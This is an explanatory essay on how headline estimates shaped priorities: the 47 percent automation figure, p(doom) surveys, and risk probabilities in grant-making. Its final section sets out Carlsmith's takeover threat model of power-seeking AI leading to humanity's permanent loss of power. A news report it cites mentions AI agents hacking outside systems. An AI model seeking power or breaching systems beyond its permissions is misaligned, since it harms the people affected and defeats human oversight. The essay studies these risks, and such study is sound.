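# How alarming headline estimates shaped AI researchers' priorities and norms

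## What headline estimates are and how to judge their influence

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on the social network X that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was more than 10 percent. He was agreeing with a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned with a similar warning. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the US Congress, then published a short post that opened by citing "a 10% chance AI causes human extinction" and immediately followed this with five demands. They included a federal agency like the ones for nuclear power and airplanes, criminal penalties for releasing AI models without certification, and mandatory insurance for AI agents.

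A headline estimate is a single figure for a risk or harm that circulates widely, usually without the method and caveats behind it. Since 2013, a few such figures have framed the discussion of AI. The best known are that 47 percent of US jobs are at high risk of automation, that one language model can emit as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes, and that AI has a 5 or 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. Researchers, funders, companies and politicians repeat these figures and sometimes act on them.

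### Where the numbers come from

In print these figures all look alike, but people make them in at least four different ways, and each way can go wrong differently.

- Some are model output. Someone writes down assumptions, feeds in data and computes a result. The 47 percent of jobs is one of these. A doubter can change an assumption and run the calculation again.
- Some are survey aggregates, which boil many people's answers down to one figure. The research group AI Impacts, for instance, polls authors at leading AI conferences about extinction. Here it matters who answered, how the question ran and which summary the reporter picked.
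- Some are one person's judgement, like Hubinger's. People in the field call such a figure a p(doom), meaning a person's own probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future). As *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 percent and the AI researcher Yann LeCun at effectively zero. Whoever picks the expert has more or less picked the number.
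- Some are extrapolations from a measurement. Someone measures a small thing, such as the power that a few chips draw, and multiplies up to a large one. The carbon of five cars belongs here. The measurement can be perfectly good and the answer still wrong, because a tenfold error in any one of the multipliers makes the result ten times too high or too low.

Survey aggregates and individual judgements are both elicited probabilities, which come from asking people because there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count. Scholars of existential risk use a wider range of methods. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* covers philosophical analysis, opinion polling, toy models and fault trees (diagrams of how small failures combine into a large one), and finds benefits and limitations in each. A model can also take experts' guesses as inputs, in which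 case its output is no more reliable than those guesses, however many decimal places it has.

### One set of answers, three headlines

The same survey answers can support very different headlines, depending on how they are aggregated. Suppose ten researchers each give a probability that AI will cause human extinction, and their answers in percent are 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 90.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. The two middle answers here are both 5 percent, so the median is 5 percent. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, which is 143 / 10, or 14.3 percent. Four of the ten people, or 40 percent, gave an answer of 10 percent or more. A newspaper could truthfully report that the typical estimate is 5 percent, that the average estimate is 14 percent, or that four in ten researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of extinction.

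Most of the gap between the median and the mean comes from one person. If the most worried researcher answered 30 instead of 90, the mean would drop to 8.3 percent, while the median and the share would not change. The median is the better guide to what an ordinary researcher thinks. But someone who considers all ten equally credible forecasters and wants a single number for weighing harms against benefits has good reason to use the mean, because it gives some weight to the possibility that the pessimist is right. The share is the easiest of the three to influence, because someone has to choose the cut-off. Six of the ten researchers answered 5 percent or more, and one answered 50 percent or more.

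In AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent, the mean was 14 percent, and nearly half of respondents gave 10 percent or more.

People often misread "a median of 5 percent" as "5 percent of researchers expect extinction", a mistake AI Impacts warned readers against. A median of 5 percent means that at least half of the respondents put the risk at 5 percent or higher. Suppose a hundred researchers all answer 5 percent. The median is 5 percent, but nobody expects extinction. If instead five are certain of extinction and ninety-five answer zero, then 5 percent of the researchers do expect it, but the median is zero. The mean is 5 percent in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. The misreading makes a worry that is common among researchers look like a fringe belief.

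### How a number gains force

A figure can affect people who know nothing about its origin. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described anchoring, in which people estimate an unknown quantity by starting from an initial value and usually adjusting it too little. In one experiment, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 percent among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

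Anchoring has held up well since. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, finds a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, and it remains large after a correction for publication bias. But the effect seems to shrink or vanish when people merely happen to see a number before making a judgement. Somebody who scrolls past "10 percent" in a headline doesn't have to compare it with an answer of their own, as Tversky and Kahneman's participants did with the number on the wheel. Anchoring therefore explains the p(doom) people give an interviewer better than it explains public alarm in general.

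Extinction estimates may depend heavily on whether people are given known probabilities for comparison. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments. Karger's team asked several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2 percent. The team then showed the same people eight or ten known probabilities of rare events and asked again. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

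The 1 in 30 million figure is not necessarily closer than the 2 percent to what people really believe. When the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several participants chose the lowest one left. Karger thought they might be badly calibrated, or might just mean "very unlikely". Reference numbers can also help. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that fewer than one American in a million dies of a bee or wasp sting. After hearing that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, closer to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. Karger did not know whether such hints improve forecasts on average, and had not yet tried the list on experts or on superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts).

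Anchoring works on one person at a time. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, by the economist Kuran and the legal scholar Sunstein (1999), is the standard account of how a belief spreads through a whole society. It starts from the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event likely when examples of it come easily to mind. In an availability cascade, this tendency reinforces itself. When some people voice a fear, the danger becomes easier to recall and so seems more plausible, which leads more people to voice it.

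Two motives drive the process. People who know little about a risk treat the apparent beliefs of others as evidence, which Kuran and Sunstein call an informational cascade. They stress that joining one is not irrational. In a reputational cascade, people endorse a view to win approval or avoid censure, whatever they privately think. Either kind can stay within one profession or circle of activists, and a research field whose members read the same few blogs seems a plausible place for one. Kuran and Sunstein call people who set out to start a cascade "availability entrepreneurs", and find them in companies and government as well as in campaign groups.

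A scare that spreads through a cascade may still be justified. Kuran and Sunstein grant that such campaigns often do good by getting the public to face problems it has long ignored. The cases they study in detail are ones where they think regulation did harm, so their article is a poor guide to how often cascades mislead. But a cascade does make the number of people who agree on an estimate a poor measure of the evidence for it. If ten commentators say 10 percent and nine of them got the figure from the tenth, there is only one independent estimate. Tversky and Kahneman had already noticed that people become more confident when several pieces of information agree, even when the pieces merely repeat each other.

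Estimates also lose caveats when people repeat them. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) quotes Hubinger's original words, which gave a personal view ("I personally think") that the chance was more than 10 percent within the next decade. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, kept the attribution and the "more than" but dropped the decade. Khanna dropped the decade and the "more than", and merged the two researchers into one who had both resigned and given the number.

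Losing the time limit made this number less scary. If the risk is the same every year, 10 percent over a decade is about 1 percent a year, while 10 percent over a century is about 0.1 percent a year. A reader who never sees the time limit can easily assume the lower risk. Tone gets lost too. Karger recalled a New York Times podcast in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15 percent. Quoted alone, that figure sounds alarming.

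### When an estimate changes the risk

An estimate is reflexive when it changes people's behaviour in a way that changes the risk being estimated. For example, a forecast that a hurricane will kill a thousand people may lead people to evacuate, so that fewer die. A forecast of rain is not reflexive, because it has no effect on the rain.

Alarming estimates are hard to score afterwards because publishing them can change the risk they describe. Suppose the chance of some AI disaster is 10 percent if nobody does anything, and publishing this figure leads companies to adopt safeguards that halve the risk to 5 percent. The original estimate was right for a world without safeguards but is now too high. If no disaster comes, that outcome is consistent with a risk of 10 percent, 5 percent or zero. Publishing an estimate could also raise the risk, for example if it persuades a government that the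 technology is powerful enough to race for.

So it matters whether a forecaster has already allowed for how people will respond to the danger, and usually nobody knows. In a later project, Karger's team brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 25 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.1 percent. The two groups barely converged after long discussion. Karger thought that part of the gap came from differences in worldview, such as beliefs about how well regulation generally works. A sceptic's low estimate may therefore partly reflect an expectation that others will take the danger seriously.

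Published estimates can also shape later estimates without changing the risk itself. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the extinction question from an AI Impacts survey. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the AI researchers who had answered the same question. About 18 percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks it likely that the models are repeating published polls. This is still an inference, which could be tested by withholding those polls from a model's training. If it is right, someone who asks a chatbot to check the 10 percent figure may just get the published estimate back, without the disagreement among researchers.

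### Judging influence

Any headline estimate raises three separate questions: was it sound, did its meaning stay the same as people repeated it, and what did people do because of it?

How sound an estimate is depends on how people produced it. Critics can rerun a model with other assumptions or repeat a measurement. No one will ever be able to score an elicited probability of extinction against an outcome, so critics have to check it indirectly, by looking at who answered and whether the answer stays the same when the question changes. Answers often change. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on AI Impacts' 2023 survey, warns that framing can greatly influence answers. For that reason, half of the respondents gave the probability of a milestone by a fixed year, while the other half gave the year for a fixed probability. Answers to the extinction question were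 more stable. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, respondents received one of three versions at random, and the median was 5 or 10 percent for each. The versions differed only modestly in wording, so this result doesn't show whether the median would hold under a change as drastic as Karger's list of rare events.

Whether an estimate was sound, whether it influenced people, and whether its effects were good are separate questions. People may ignore a careful estimate, or pick up a useful habit because of a badly made one. So a reader can't conclude that a figure did harm just because it was wrong, or that it was right just because its effects were good.

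The third question is the hardest, because showing influence means showing that people did something they would not otherwise have done. Timing alone is the weakest evidence of this. Lawmakers called for new AI rules in the same week that Hubinger's figure appeared, but BNN Bloomberg lists other causes for alarm that also fit the timing, including AI agents that had hacked outside systems and safety researchers who had quit their companies.

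A reason stated in a document is better evidence of influence. Khanna cited the 10 percent estimate and then listed the demands, which at least ties the number to the proposals. But people sometimes give reasons after the fact, and a politician who already wanted a federal agency might cite whichever figure was in the news.

A measured change with a comparison is even stronger evidence. Suppose an alarming estimate about the energy use of language models appears, and the share of language-model papers reporting their energy use then rises from 5 to 25 percent. In a neighbouring field that the estimate did not concern, the share rises from 5 to 15 percent over the same years. The estimate can account for at most the 10-point difference between the two increases, and only if the shares in both fields would otherwise have risen by the same amount.

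The best evidence of influence is an experiment that randomly assigns who sees the number. Economists have done this with research findings. *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy* cites a 2021 article by Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini with experimental evidence from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities on how research affects policy. Such experiments are rarely possible for headline estimates, because the people whose decisions matter have usually all seen the headline before anyone thinks of running one.

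## The 47 percent jobs estimate, 2013 to 2019

The oldest of the famous AI figures is the estimate that about 47 percent of US employment was in jobs at high risk of being taken over by computers. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, published it in *The Future of Employment* (2013).

Economists already had a good explanation of past automation, which was that computers replace people in routine tasks, meaning those that follow explicit rules. Frey and Osborne thought this explanation would soon stop holding. In 2004 two economists had used a left turn against oncoming traffic as an example of a task too complicated to write rules for, but in 2010 Google announced self-driving cars. Employment statistics couldn't yet show the effects of technology that hardly anyone had installed, so Frey and Osborne asked machine learning researchers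 instead.

### How the estimate works

Frey and Osborne used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists each occupation's tasks and scores the abilities it requires. They matched it with official job counts, which left 702 occupations covering about 97 percent of US employment.

Drawing on a workshop in Oxford, Frey and Osborne and a group of machine learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand, 1 for automatable and 0 for not. They asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the job's tasks, given enough data. An occupation got a 1 only if they judged all of its tasks automatable, and they labelled only the occupations they felt surest about. The economists Coelli and Borland (2019) reprint the list in *Behind the headline number*, with 37 occupations labelled 1, including cashiers, taxi drivers and accountants, and 33 labelled 0, including surgeons, clergy and waiters.

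That left 632 occupations without a label. To label these, Frey and Osborne identified three engineering bottlenecks, kinds of work they expected to stay hard for machines for the next decade or two. They chose nine O*NET scores to represent the bottlenecks.

- Perception and manipulation means things like handling irregular objects in a cluttered room. The scores are finger dexterity, manual dexterity and how often the job involves cramped spaces.
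- Creative intelligence means coming up with ideas that are both new and valuable. The scores are originality and knowledge of the fine arts.
- Social intelligence has four scores: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

O*NET gives examples for the levels of each ability. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges quickly is medium and open-heart surgery is high.

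A Gaussian process classifier did the rest. This is a statistical model that learns from labelled examples and assumes that similar cases have similar answers. Each occupation is a point with nine coordinates. For an unlabelled occupation, the model computes a hidden score f, which depends most on the labelled occupations nearest to it, and converts the score into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

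A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of about 0.85 gives 0.7. For an occupation far from every labelled one, the score falls back to 0 and the probability to 0.5.

The model allows for errors in the experts' labels, so its answer can differ from theirs even for an occupation they labelled. *Automation and the future of work* (Osborne and Frey, 2018) gives the example of waiters, whom the experts considered safe but the model did not. Osborne and Frey think the opening of a waiterless restaurant chain proved the model right, though one chain is weak evidence about a whole occupation.

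In the last step, Frey and Osborne called an occupation high risk if its probability of automation was above 0.7. They counted every worker in those occupations and arrived at 47 percent of employment. Another 19 percent fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33 percent fell below 0.3.

The total depends a lot on this cut-off. Coelli and Borland repeated the count with slightly different employment data and got 48 percent at the original cut-off, 64 percent at a cut-off of 0.5, and 31 percent at 0.9.

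Frey and Osborne tested their model by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. They measured how often it ranked a random automatable occupation above a random non-automatable one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1, and theirs averaged 0.894. That's a good result from so few examples, but it only shows that the model can reproduce the labellers' judgments. If they were wrong about accountants, a model that matched them perfectly would be wrong too. Even the University of Oxford's *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects*, a case study written to demonstrate the paper's impact, concludes only that the results are "at least self-consistent".

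Coelli and Borland think the labellers were wrong about accountants. O*NET's task list for that job includes interviewing workers and recommending changes to a company's operations, which seems well beyond the software of 2013. Today's language models seem closer to doing these tasks, but the question was about the equipment of the time. Coelli and Borland also found that manual dexterity, one of the bottlenecks that should protect a job from automation, is higher on average in Frey and Osborne's high-risk occupations than in their low-risk ones, 36 against 22 on their scale. They suspect that the hand labels caused this.

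### How "could" became "will"

The 47 percent figure is an estimate of what is technically possible. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, and didn't forecast which new jobs would appear. Their time frame was "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

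But "The Future of Employment" also suggests treating the probabilities as a rough timeline, and states that high-probability occupations "are likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". A reader could reasonably take that sentence as a forecast.

People who repeated the estimate usually made its time frame firmer. The New Statesman described a "startling prediction" that 47 percent of American jobs would be at risk by the 2030s. Even critics of the estimate summarised it as the share of jobs that machines could do within 10 to 20 years, omitting the original "perhaps".

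Osborne and Frey objected in April 2018 that people had read an "employment apocalypse" into their work, and wrote, "Our study wasn't even a prediction." Fourteen months later their own institution, the Oxford Martin School, published a feature, *Robot-proof* (2019), that introduced the paper as "a startling prediction about the future of work". Seven years after the paper's publication, the New Statesman asked Frey whether he stood by the research, and he called it "the most methodologically solid prediction out there". In the same interview he complained that people confuse jobs at risk of automation with jobs that will be automated. I think that confusion is easier to forgive because Frey also calls the research a prediction.

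Frey and Osborne's best defence is historical. In 1900 over 40 percent of the US workforce was in agriculture, and now less than 2 percent is. They argue that someone assessing the technology of 1900 would have reached a figure close to theirs. This is a good answer to anyone who takes their estimate to mean 47 percent unemployment, because the decline of farm work did not leave two-fifths of Americans without jobs. However, that decline took most of a century, much longer than a decade or two.

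### One occupation, two methods

The best-known reply came from Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, three economists in Germany. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), they objected that machines take over tasks, whereas Frey and Osborne had scored whole occupations. An occupation consists of many tasks, and two people with the same job title may do quite different ones.

"The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries" (2016) used PIAAC, an international survey in which adults report what they do at work. It matched the American respondents to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, modelled how those probabilities vary with the tasks people reported, and used the model to give each worker an individual probability. It kept Frey and Osborne's 70 percent cut-off for high risk, and only 9 percent of US workers were above it. The average across 21 countries was also 9 percent,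 with 6 percent in Korea and 12 percent in Austria.

Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks show how the totals differ. Frey and Osborne gave this occupation a 98 percent probability of automation. That is above the cut-off, so the occupation-based method counts every clerk as being at high risk.

Arntz and colleagues found in survey data that only 24 percent of such clerks have jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. If these were the only clerks whose individual probability stayed above 70 percent, the task-based method would put 240 of the 1,000 at high risk. This is a simplification, since the actual model uses many more characteristics than these two. The contrast is even greater for retail salespeople, whose probability is 92 percent even though only 4 percent of them work without either kind of contact.

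The other 760 clerks are not necessarily safe. Many could have automation probabilities of 50 or 60 percent and still be left out of the headline figure. A task that a human currently does face to face does not necessarily need a human. In a summary of their work, the World Economic Forum's *A robot is coming for your job?* (2016), the economists judged such tasks unlikely to be automated soon "without extraordinary effort and costs". Osborne and Frey reply that companies simplify work so that machines can do it. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different tasks depending on soil and weather, and tractors eventually did nearly all of them.

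Coelli and Borland also think that most of the difference between 47 and 9 percent arises because the survey data sort workers into only 39 broad groups of occupations. Suppose half the workers in a group have an occupation with a 95 percent probability of automation, half have one with a 15 percent probability, and both halves give similar answers about their tasks. A model that can't distinguish them gives everyone a probability of about 55 percent. The share at high risk then falls from 50 percent to zero, even though nobody has found any variation within either occupation. If Coelli and Borland are right, the objection about bundles of tasks is still sound, but the 9 percent estimate is not a good measure of how much it matters.

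Osborne and Frey also objected that the model of Arntz and colleagues includes sex, education and income. It therefore predicts that a female taxi driver with a doctorate is less likely to lose her job to self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades.

In *Automation, skills use and training*, a 2018 study for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini improved on some of the earlier methods. They left out the demographic variables, chose survey questions that matched the bottlenecks to automation, and used finer occupational categories from the Canadian part of the survey. They found that 14 percent of jobs across 32 countries had a probability of automation above 70 percent, and another 32 percent had a probability between 50 and 70 percent.

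This 14 percent covers 32 countries, while the 47 percent it is often compared with covers only the US. The New Statesman gives the OECD's figure for the US as 10 percent. The country figures range from 6 percent in Norway to 33 percent in Slovakia. Osborne and Frey point out that the median job in the OECD study has a 48 percent probability of automation. So the two studies differ less about the typical job than about how many jobs have a very high or very low probability of automation.

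The OECD's result was distorted in the same ways as the original. The Economist's *A study finds nearly half of jobs are vulnerable to automation* added the 14 percent to the 32 percent, while IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018) used the 14 percent alone, so readers could come away from the same study either alarmed or relieved. In a policy brief, the OECD (2018) wrote that "only one in seven jobs may be lost to automation", although the study had estimated how many jobs machines could do, not how many would be lost.

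All three totals also depend on the same 70 labels. Arntz and colleagues, like Nedelkoska and Quintini, applied the Oxford group's judgements to finer data rather than asking new experts which occupations machines could take over. The 9 and 14 percent estimates are therefore not two independent findings against the 47 percent estimate, and if the labellers misjudged the technology, the mistake affects all three.

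### Checking against employment

By 2019 there was enough data for a first comparison of the estimate with actual changes in employment. Coelli and Borland, of the University of Melbourne, examined US employment in 701 of the occupations from 2013 to 2018. Employment grew by about 7.4 percent in the high-risk occupations and about 10.9 percent in the rest. The number of personal care aides, one of the high-risk occupations, nearly doubled, from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

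Coelli and Borland accept that growth in high-risk jobs does not refute an estimate of what is technically possible. They asked only whether the probabilities help predict which occupations grow more slowly. On their own, the probabilities help slightly. But economists had been classifying occupations as routine or non-routine and manual or cognitive since 2003, and once Coelli and Borland accounted for these categories, the probabilities had no statistically detectable effect.

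This result is disappointing for a method that was meant to cover more than routine work, but it isn't decisive. Five years is short for a process that might take twenty, and the period ended before language models were of much use to employers. Still, anyone planning policy in 2019 would have done about as well with the older categories.

### Who used the number

The clearest documented effect was in Oxford. The Oxford Martin School writes that the paper led to its Programme on the Future of Work, which it established with support from the bank Citi. The two researchers also wrote *Technology at Work* (2015), a report in Citi's own series.

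Government economists and international bodies reused the method as well as the number. A University of Oxford case study lists many of these uses. President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers matched the probabilities to hourly wages to see which workers automation would hit hardest. The World Bank extended the estimate to developing countries and estimated that two-thirds of jobs there were at risk. The Bank of England's chief economist said up to 15 million British and 80 million American jobs were at risk. A review of working practices for British Prime Minister Theresa May also cited the paper.

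Researchers in other countries applied the American probabilities to their own mix of occupations. Arntz and colleagues cite results of about 35 percent for Finland and 59 percent for Germany, but their own task-based figure for Germany was 12 percent. The German labour ministry's 2016 white paper on work cited both the Oxford estimate and a study of individual employees' activities.

Most of this happened before the paper had passed peer review. *The future of employment* came out as a working paper in 2013 and in a journal in 2016, with changes that the University of Oxford describes as minor. The BBC had already turned the paper's probabilities into an online tool in 2015, "Will a robot take your job?", which got 1.3 million views on its first day.

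The estimate's effect on government policy is harder to establish. The White House reports called for investment in AI, more education and training, and help for workers who change jobs. The British and German documents also stressed skills. Governments recommend these measures in most economic conditions and might well have done so without the estimate. The "high risk" category did prove useful for retraining, where the ranking of occupations matters more than the 47 percent figure. The OECD calculated that 20 to 50 percent of high-risk occupations, depending on the group of countries, have an acceptable route into a safer occupation with at most six months of training.

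People have connected the figure with Finland's trial of a basic income, a regular payment without conditions. The New Statesman reported that Olli Kangas, one of the trial's chief architects, cited Frey and Osborne. But the order of events suggests that the estimate did not lead to the trial. According to Kangas's *Making of the Finnish basic income experiment*, the trial began as a single line in the programme of the government that took office in May 2015. Kangas's team won the contract to design it and started work that October, after the decision had been made.

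The government's stated motives were broader, too. *Basic Income (BI) Experiment in Finland* (Kangas, 2018) lists changes in the labour market and the "4th industrial revolution", but also bureaucracy and benefit rules that make work pay too little. *Basic Income Experiment in Finland* (Kangas and Kalliomaa-Puha, 2016) gives much the same list. The experiment's design fits the concern about benefit rules best, because a trial limited to unemployed people could show whether a basic income encourages them to take jobs, but not how a society would cope with too few jobs. Kela, the Finnish social insurance agency, paid 2,000 unemployed people 560 euros a month and found small effects on employment and better mental wellbeing (*Basic income experiment*, 2020).

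The estimate probably helped the campaign for basic income. The Citizen's Income Trust published an article saying that the robot argument for basic income became fashionable after such headline figures. Frey himself does not support the policy. He told the New Statesman that replacing current welfare systems with a universal payment would worsen inequality, and that he preferred topping up low incomes through the tax system.

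### What reached AI researchers

The figure's documented influence is mostly on economists, officials and the public. AI researchers were closely involved in making it, but there is little evidence that it changed what they worked on or how they published.

In *The future of employment*, Frey and Osborne thank Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey for suggestions. All four were early researchers on the risks of AI. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre for research on existential risk, whose website also carries the paper. Because they were thinking about advanced AI before the 47 percent estimate existed, their later work is not evidence that the estimate influenced them.

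In its case study of the paper's effects, the University of Oxford lists no change in AI research. This is only weak evidence that there was none, because British universities write these case studies about effects outside academia. The closest example in the case study is a 2016 parliamentary inquiry at which Osborne and others gave evidence. The committee recommended a standing commission on AI, based at the Alan Turing Institute, to examine the technology's social, ethical and legal implications.

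The effect is easier to see among people who measure automation. After 2013, much of their research was aimed at correcting the 47 percent estimate, and they moved from assessing occupations towards assessing smaller units. The consulting firm McKinsey, which also drew on the paper, estimated that machines could fully automate only 5 percent of occupations, but at least 30 percent of the activities in about 60 percent of occupations. A later OECD study, *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, again used AI experts' judgements, but had them rate about 100 separate skills and abilities instead of whether machines could do a whole job. Most studies of exposure to language models have since scored tasks as well.

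## Risk probabilities in grants and career advice, 2015 to 2023

The 47 percent estimate mostly influenced economists and officials. Estimates of existential risk had a smaller audience at first, but it included people who decide which AI research to fund. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. They needed probabilities to compare AI with problems as different as malaria and nuclear war.

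### How a probability becomes a priority

The expected value of an action is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Effective altruists usually consider three things when choosing a problem to work on. Importance covers how much is at stake and how likely the harm is. Neglectedness is how little other people are doing, which matters because the first people to work on a problem can usually do the most useful tasks. Tractability is how much progress extra work would make.

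Suppose a donor has $10 million and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI kills all 8 billion people. Few others work on the problem, so the donor guesses that the money would remove one ten-thousandth of the risk. The expected number of lives saved is

8,000,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.0001 = 80,000

If a health charity can save a life for $5,000, the same $10 million would save 2,000 people there, so spending it on AI would be 40 times as effective.

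Suppose a sceptic persuades the donor to lower the probability from 10 percent to 1 percent. The expected number of lives saved falls to 8,000, which is still more than the health charity would save. The probability would have to drop below 0.25 percent before the donor should switch to the health charity. The guess that the money would remove one ten-thousandth of the risk matters as much as the 10 percent, and it is even harder to check. If the money would remove only a millionth of the risk, it would save 800 lives in expectation, fewer than the health charity, even at 10 percent. Headlines report the probability of doom but hardly ever how much of the risk a donation would remove.

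### Open Philanthropy's early case

The most important funder to reason this way was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It began working on AI safety in 2015. Its review from that time, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, contains no probability of catastrophe. The staff looked into the subject because the stakes seemed high and few philanthropists were paying attention. The two best-known institutes in the field each had a budget of about $1 million a year, and Elon Musk had just given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with such risks, to pass on to researchers.

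In 2015 the institute released an open letter on AI research priorities, signed by many leading AI researchers, which seems to have influenced Open Philanthropy more than any numerical estimate. Open Philanthropy's staff weren't sure whether the signatories were really worried about losing control of AI. They thought that if the signatories were worried, that was a reason to take the danger more seriously, and that if they had signed without thinking about it, that was also concerning, because the people best placed to examine the problem weren't doing so. The second argument is a reasonable one about neglect, but it would have made the cause look better whatever the researchers believed.

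The case included a probability a year later, when Karnofsky announced in a May 2016 post with the same main title that Open Philanthropy, which he led, would make AI a major priority. He put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10 percent or more, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The risk of catastrophe is a separate estimate, which also depends on how likely such AI is to cause one. Karnofsky expected the effects of AI to be mostly good, and his rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident did "not have a high overall likelihood", though perhaps high enough to matter given the stakes.

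Still, the 10 percent estimate affected the decision. Karnofsky wrote that if the chance of transformative AI within 20 years were negligible, AI would remain a focus area but get lower priority. Few people in this history said so directly what they would have done with a different number. He also listed reasons for doubt, including that he might be in an echo chamber of like-minded advisers. He thought publicity about AI risk had already contributed to inaccurate media coverage and could lead to premature regulation. To test his plans, his team asked to talk with 35 AI researchers, favouring likely critics. Twenty-five agreed, and the team found fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, though a few prominent people who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk.

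*More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an article from 2016, partly credits the Future of Life Institute with winning Karnofsky over. In *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that many judgement calls drive this kind of philanthropy, and that Open Philanthropy deliberately gives great weight to the views of individual leaders and programme officers. According to a post on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog, Open Philanthropy had given about $7.5 million for work on AI risk by October 2016, including $5.5 million to start a research centre at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

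### Ord's 1 in 10

Karnofsky had given no figure, but the philosopher Toby Ord did in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at 1 in 10, compared with 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. These are his personal judgements, and they include existential catastrophes other than extinction.

Ord scored every danger on the same scale, so they can be ranked. By his estimates, AI is three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics and a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war. This ranking is probably more useful to a donor than his 10 percent estimate for AI, since someone who overestimates every risk can still rank them correctly.

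80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, used the same reasoning. It compares problems by scale, neglectedness and solvability, which are close to Open Philanthropy's three criteria. Its 2022 profile of AI risk put the chance of an existential catastrophe between 3 and 50 percent. The nonprofit could recommend AI safety at either end of that wide range, because so few people were working on the problem. A reader deciding whether to retrain therefore didn't need an estimate more precise than "at least a few percent".

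### Carlsmith's six premises

Ord's estimate is hard to argue with because it is a single judgement. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, broke the question into parts in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. He set out six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

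| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use do seek power this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
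| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities in the table gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5 percent. He gives the third premise only 40 percent because testing and fear of liability might stop companies from using unsafe systems, and because selecting strongly against power-seeking in training might help a lot. He also gives the fifth 40 percent, because a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, and governments might act after such a shock.

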